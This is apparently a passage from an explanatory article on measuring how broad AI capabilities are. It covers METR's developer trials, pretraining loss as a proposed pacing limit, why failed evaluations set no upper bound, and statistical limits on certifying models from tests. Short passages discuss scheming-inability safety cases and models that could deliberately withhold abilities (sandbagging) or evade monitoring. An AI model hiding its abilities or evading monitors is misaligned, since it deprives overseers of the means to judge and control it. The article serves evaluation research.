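At the benchmark's pass rate of 50%, the developer would save time, needing 50 minutes on average. If only half of the passing patches were good enough, *p* would be 25% and the average would rise to 65 minutes. METR says only that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

The second trial covered more than 800 tasks, but METR considers it a poor guide to the true effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Others ran several AI agents at once while working on something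 else, so they could not easily say how long one task had taken.

If developers withhold some tasks from a trial, it can miss a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the tasks it doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its trial found, but cannot say by how much.

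This kind of trial measures how useful a tool is for particular people's work, not the breadth of its capabilities. A tool that does one common chore well could save more time than one that can do many rare chores.

### Tasks that require judgement

Software can check much of the work in programming. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks from AI research that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America gives the results of two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

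The first result depends on how demanding METR's employees are. In the maintainer study, a baseline of human patches reduced the gap by 11 points. A similar baseline for test designs would show how often the employees find a colleague's idea useful. The number of designs also matters, because if a model produced 20 and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

A test of judgement could have a simpler format, in which a model sees pairs of research proposals and picks the one in each pair that experts prefer. The test would need many pairs. With only 100, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. If ten models guessed independently, the highest score would average about 58%, so a top score of 60% would be weak evidence that any model had judgement better than chance.

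### A gap in ability or in grading?

METR's results could mean that AI systems are worse at judgement than at coding and mathematics. They could also mean that judgement is harder to grade. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, even an excellent judge will get a mediocre score.

Noisy grading cannot easily explain why models do worse than people on the same items, however, because it lowers both scores. It may even make the gap look smaller. Suppose that 20% of the experts' labels are wrong, so that people who always pick the better proposal match only 80% of them, while a model matches 62%. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, and it picks the better proposal with probability *a*, it will match the labels with probability

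0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*).

Setting this equal to 0.62 gives *a* = 0.70. The real gap would then be 30 points instead of 18.

This argument assumes that the labels are equally fair to people and models, which may not be true. Researchers who trained in the same field as the experts might share their preferences, including the mistaken ones, and the test would count this as better judgement. The same problem affects METR's employees when they score test designs. A more convincing test would try both proposals in each pair to see which one worked, although this would be slow and expensive.

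Models can also be truly less able at some kinds of work because that work is hard to grade. If developers cannot easily score the work, they cannot easily use reinforcement learning on it. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which fits this explanation.

The evidence so far favours a real gap in ability, at least in judging arguments, but two tasks are too few to show how large it is.

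### Test trends beside a company's internal evidence

Companies can compare test scores with a lot of information that outsiders can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a rare case in which an outside evaluator could also make such comparisons. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

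Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz explains that the scores for public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The exact factor still depends on the spacing of the index, which is a convention.

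METR also interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's research, and forecasts for a future model. Some of this evidence could reveal errors that benchmarks share. For instance, if all the benchmarks suit recent training methods too well, another benchmark may not expose the problem, but a record of what researchers delegate to AI might.

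Readers cannot make that check themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It says that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers know that METR had evidence beyond the index, but not how closely that evidence agreed with the index or how independent of it it was. Even without redactions, the assessment would not settle how broad the models' capabilities are, because it concerns the pace of progress on well-specified tasks.

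### A measure that needs no list of tasks

Training loss avoids the choice of tasks and graders altogether. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 as it reaches them, the loss is (2.30 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3 = 1.53. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, here about 4.6, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words.

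Text contains traces of many human activities, and a model that understands an activity can predict text about it better, so a fall in loss might reflect a gain in breadth. But the collection of text is still a task distribution, in which every token counts equally. Suppose one token in 100 depends on solving a hard problem. If a model's probability of predicting those tokens correctly rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls by only 0.022. Multiplying the probability of every correct token by about 1.02 has the same effect, so the same fall in loss could come from a new skill or from slightly better guesses everywhere.

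### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure for all developers. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of AI's abilities come from training better predictors, and that other methods mainly harness those abilities. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

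*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In relative terms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

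Nobody chose the items in this test to separate current models, so the acceleration is useful evidence alongside the benchmark trends. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the set of unseen text is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures do not correct for this change, they may hide some of the earlier progress. A developer could also lower the loss on code by putting more code into the training data, without making the model better at anything else.

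Training losses are even harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25, its loss per token is 1.39. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5 predicts the word equally well, but its loss per token is 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, provided both models predict the same text.

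Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 50%, but he does not know which abilities. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor above zero, of unknown value. A model that goes from 0.9 to 0.7 has closed two thirds of the distance to the floor if the floor is 0.6, and one third if it is 0.3.

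### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered in December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the examples from Kaplan's article:

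| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with about the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

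These examples show that loss cannot replace tests of the finished model. But the index isn't necessarily the better measure of breadth, because many of its benchmarks cover mathematics and coding, which reinforcement learning targets. GPT-4.5 might be closer to o3 on work that nobody can check automatically. OpenAI's loss figures are not enough to tell whether it is, since they come from code too.

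Training loss and test scores sometimes agree. Anthropic's latest unreleased model, from November 2026, has a much lower loss and a clearly higher index score than the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same article. At OpenAI, however, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while benchmark scores rose greatly. Most of that progress must have come from later stages of training and from giving models more time to reason.

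Kaplan's other two objections concern limits on loss. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit as one part of a wider set of rules, but in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* they give an extreme example of how a developer could evade one. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing the letter, because it gives those tokens a probability of zero.

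Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability would again require developers to choose a set of tasks and decide how much each counts.

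## What no set of behavioural tests can establish

Even if developers agreed on the tasks, their weights and the spacing of the ability scale, they would see only what a system did on the tests they ran, however many that was. A claim about breadth also covers untested tasks. When the system fails a task, someone must also decide whether it lacks the ability or might succeed under other conditions.

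### Why failures are weaker evidence than successes

If a system completes a task under fair conditions, it can do that task at least sometimes. If it fails, we know only that it did not do the task when asked in that way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but that no evaluation can set an upper limit on what a system can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance.

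The main example is GPT-4 Turbo on a test of buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The model at first exploited only 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The 5% score therefore did not show the limit of what the model could do.

A right answer doesn't "conclusively" show that a model has a capability unless the test conditions are fair, since a model can also answer correctly by luck or from memory. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that a test score supports statistical predictions only about tasks from the same set.

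A failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation for it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses language models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, in which case the failure resembles poor eyesight more than an inability to count.

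Even a detailed explanation of why a task is impossible can be wrong. In *Skeptic* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to make a robot perform tasks, and the coordinating agent abandoned some tasks because it judged a necessary step impossible. The paper lists judgments of this kind that proved false when another run of the experiment succeeded at the same task in at least 90% of new trials. In several cases, the agent cited accurate measurements, such as an object moving only 1.9 cm, but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The list includes only judgments that turned out to be false, so it does not show how often such judgments are wrong.

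### When repeated failure is good evidence

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to bring out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the system lacks it. This is true of a single weak attempt, but many serious attempts can make inability much more probable. How much more depends on how likely each would have been to succeed if the system had the capability.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for tests that try to provoke harmful output, and it works for abilities too. Let *q*₁ be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the model has the ability, and *q*₀ the probability that it appears to succeed if the model does not. After *n* independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by a factor of

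((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))^*n*.

Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without it never appears to succeed (*q*₀ = 0). The table shows the probability that the model has the ability, given that every attempt has failed.

| Chance that an attempt would reveal the ability | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 20 failures |
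|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 3% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 45% |

Five failures of a good method are therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than 20 failures of a poor one. For a failure to be evidence, the method must also work less often on models without the ability. In one of Kaur's examples, an attempt succeeds 90% of the time if the model has the ability and 10% if it doesn't, so a single failure changes the odds by a factor of 9. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five failures change the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

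The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would fail under every method the evaluators know, perhaps because it needs a tool that nobody has built. However many attempts fail, the odds that the model has the ability can drop at most fivefold, for example from an even chance to about 17%. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help, and trying different tools and kinds of training helps only if one of them supplies what was missing.

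Developers rely on this kind of reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual argument that a system is unable to cause serious harm. Testers design simpler "proxy tasks" that any dangerous system should be able to do, train the system to do them, and find that it still fails. The argument needs several further assumptions:

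- The proxy tasks are no harder than the dangerous activity.
- Training reliably brings out the ability to do them.
- The system will not gain the ability while it is in use.
- The testers are about as good as users, and the system itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the argument to cyberattacks, asks evaluators to keep improving their prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. It offers no evidence for its assumption that it has identified all the main reasons a test might miss an ability. It also acknowledges that a government with a private collection of software flaws might train the model better than the evaluators can. A low threshold for concern leaves some room for such errors, but nobody knows how much is enough.

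The number of tests can make this evidence look stronger than it is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that a model had neither basic awareness of its situation nor the stealth of a highly skilled person. The review objects that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It also argues, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision.

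All of these arguments depend on the model's cooperation. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that deliberately withholds it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at finding its dangerous abilities. This would show that attackers with fewer resources are unlikely to succeed, which is a narrower claim than that the model cannot do the task, and easier to support. The evaluators lose their advantage if somebody steals the model and puts more work into it than they did.

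### What 300 tests without a failure show

Statistics can give a firmer answer to the more limited question of how high a system's failure rate could be. Suppose a system passes 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a perfect result less likely, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The minimum number of tests needed to support a 1% limit is 299. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

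The confidence level describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 1%. If an evaluator applied the same rule to many systems with failure rates of 1% or more, at most about 5% of them would pass.

For other numbers of tests, the limit is approximately 3/*n*:

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
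|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column shows why a model can pass every test and still fail many times in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that people often send a model orders of magnitude more requests than its evaluators did. Rare failures will then appear even if the requests are exactly the same kind as the tests.

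If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, its success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this figure as its cut-off for a practically impossible task. But a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time.

These figures apply only to tasks drawn from the same source as the tests, in the same proportions. Suppose all 300 tests were in English, but a fifth of users' tasks are in other languages. The system could pass every test and still fail all of those tasks, giving it an overall failure rate of at least 20%.

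The tests must also be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 questions in ten versions each, they may count as only 30, in which case the limit is about 10%, not 1%.

Undetected failures also weaken the bound. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they draw conclusions from a count of zero. If the grader misses half of an AI system's failures, 300 apparent passes can only bound the failure rate at about 2%.

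It takes more tests to tell two low failure rates apart than to rule out one of them. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. If every answer is harmless, 300 prompts shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5, and it takes 458 to shift them tenfold. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 harmless answers shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

Kaur also finds that when the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a perfect result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a result with exactly one harmful answer. One harmful answer still supports the lower rate, because we would expect about five at 1% and two or three at 0.5%.

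### Certifying an average in many environments

The 300-test bound covers one source of tasks, but a claim about breadth usually covers many. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They define a capability as a summary of a model's performance across the family, and they assume the evaluator sees only the model's answers. Their result depends on whether the claim is about averages or about every task.

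Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the model's average error rate in each of *m* environments, such as different countries or professions, so that all *m* estimates are within ε of the true rates with probability at least 1 − δ. Random sampling makes this possible without any assumption about how the model works.

The number of tests needed depends on how much the environments overlap. If they do not overlap, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately, which takes a number of tests proportional to *m*/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable even if the evaluator only wants to know the error rate in the model's worst environment.

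If the environments overlap, one set of tests can serve them all. Let *p*ᵢ(*z*) be the weight that environment *i* gives to task *z*, and *q*(*z*) the weight that the evaluator gives to it in the test. The mismatch between them is

χ²(*p*ᵢ, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*z*)² / *q*(*z*) − 1.

The evaluator looks for the test weights that make the largest mismatch as small as possible. This smallest value is the χ²-radius, *V*, and the number of tests needed is at most proportional to

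(1 + *V*) log(*m*/δ) / ε².

Suppose, for example, that an insurance company has 100 offices that all do the same two kinds of work, claims and letters, but the share of claims varies from 20% to 80%. The best test is half claims and half letters. For an office with 80% claims, the mismatch is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1 = 0.36. No office has a larger mismatch, so 1 + *V* is 1.36. If each office instead did a single kind of work that no other office did, 1 + *V* would be 100.

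To estimate the result for the office with 80% claims, the evaluator weights each claim in the test by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each letter by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the model gets 90% of claims and 60% of letters right, the estimate for that office is 84%. The evaluator can estimate the results for the other 99 offices by reweighting the same answers.

Wu and colleagues also show that their sample size is close to the best possible. Even with strong overlap, the number of tests must grow with the logarithm of the number of environments. Their proof that *V* itself matters also assumes, roughly, that no environment gives very rare tasks far more weight than the test does.

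The method can cover infinitely many environments if each is close enough to one of a finite set. In the insurance example, an office could have any share of claims between 20% and 80%. If the evaluator tolerates an error of 5 percentage points, 12 evenly spaced mixtures are enough to represent the whole range.

These results assume that the evaluator knows how each environment weights its tasks. The insurance company could count its claims and letters, but nobody has a comparable list of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. The theory shows how an evaluator who can name several plausible task distributions could test for all of them at once, but the results would still depend on the task distribution.

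### Certifying a rule that must always hold

Some claims allow few or no exceptions, such as "this model can add any two numbers up to a million". A low average error rate is not enough to support them, because a model could make all its errors on a small group of inputs that the tests miss.

Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, simple networks that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. They consider inputs of *n* bits and let an output of 1 stand for a failure. The evaluator may make *T* tests, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and has to estimate the total number of failures to within *M*. If

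*T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*n* − 2),

no procedure can do this with a success probability of at least two thirds for every circuit above a modest size. (The formal theorem holds for all sufficiently large *n*.)

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. Under the condition above, the tests miss the block at least three quarters of the time, and the evaluator then sees only passes from either circuit. No estimate of the number of failures can be within *M* of both zero and 2*M* + 1, so if the two kinds of circuit are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least three eighths of the time. The faulty circuit can be small, because it only needs to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

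The same reasoning applies to addition. Two numbers up to about a million take 20 bits each, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible questions. Imagine a model that adds correctly except when the first number is 731,902 and the second is between 400,000 and 400,100, so that it gets 101 questions wrong. If the faulty block could be anywhere, even 2.7 billion tests would not be enough to estimate the number of errors to within 50.

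This is consistent with the 300-test bound. The model would almost certainly pass 300 random additions, and we could correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 1% of such additions. The claim that it always adds correctly would still be false.

The theorem shows that such a model is possible, but training may rarely produce models whose errors are so well hidden. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. For an evaluator, passing the tests is not evidence that the hidden block is absent.

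Knowing something about a model's structure can change this completely. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which pick some of the input bits and report whether the number of ones among them is odd. Suppose the right function uses bits 1 and 2, and the wrong one uses bits 1 and 3. They disagree whenever bits 2 and 3 differ, which is half the time. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one cannot limit its errors to a small region, and it has less than a 0.1% chance of passing ten random tests. But the evaluator has to know beforehand that the system is a parity function, and nobody knows anything as strong about a large language model.

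### Different mechanisms behind the same answers

Behavioural tests also do not show how a system reaches its answers. *Knowing how to measure*, an essay on what AI researchers could learn from psychology, uses the example of a child's multiplication test. The test measures how well the child multiplies, but does not show whether the child memorised the tables, drew pictures of apples, found a private method or made lucky guesses.

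The mechanism matters when we want to predict answers to questions outside the test. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. A program that stores all 8,100 answers would get the same perfect score as a program that calculates them, even on a test that covered every case, but only the program that calculates would get 123 + 456 right. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation, as the test scores do here.

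Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. The difference does not always matter to a user. A model that has memorised the answer to every question it will be asked in its job can do that job without the general ability, although it would fail as soon as the job changed.

More tests can rule out some mechanisms, especially if we add a reasonable assumption about the system. For example, there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any model could store sums for. If a model correctly adds 300 random pairs, it is therefore not looking the answers up in a complete table. This conclusion depends on the storage limit as well as on the model's answers.

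It still does not follow that the model adds correctly in general. Suppose its method fails when a carry has to pass through five or more columns whose digits each add up to 9, as in 999,995 + 5. This happens in only about one in 15,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the model would pass 300 random tests about 98% of the time. An evaluator who suspected this weakness could find it with a single question. But the model could have many other weaknesses, and a set of tests can only detect those that somebody thought to test for or that a test happened to trigger.

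Behavioural tests could establish that a model can add numbers of any length if the evaluator knew that it used one fixed rule for every column and passed the carry along correctly. The rule would have only 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so the evaluator could check them all. Without this assumption about the mechanism, correct answers in all 200 cases would not guarantee a correct answer to the next addition.

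Evidence from inside the model could support such an assumption. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when behaviour leaves several explanations open, researchers may have to examine a model's internal representations and intervene on them. For addition, they might find a part of the model that seems to represent the carry. If changing that part changed the next digit by one, in every column and for many numbers, this would be good evidence that the model was calculating sums rather than remembering them.

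Such evidence would also be incomplete, because researchers can try an intervention on only a limited number of inputs, and the model might use another method for the rest. To certify that the model adds correctly for all numbers, they would also have to show that no other part of the model could change the answer.
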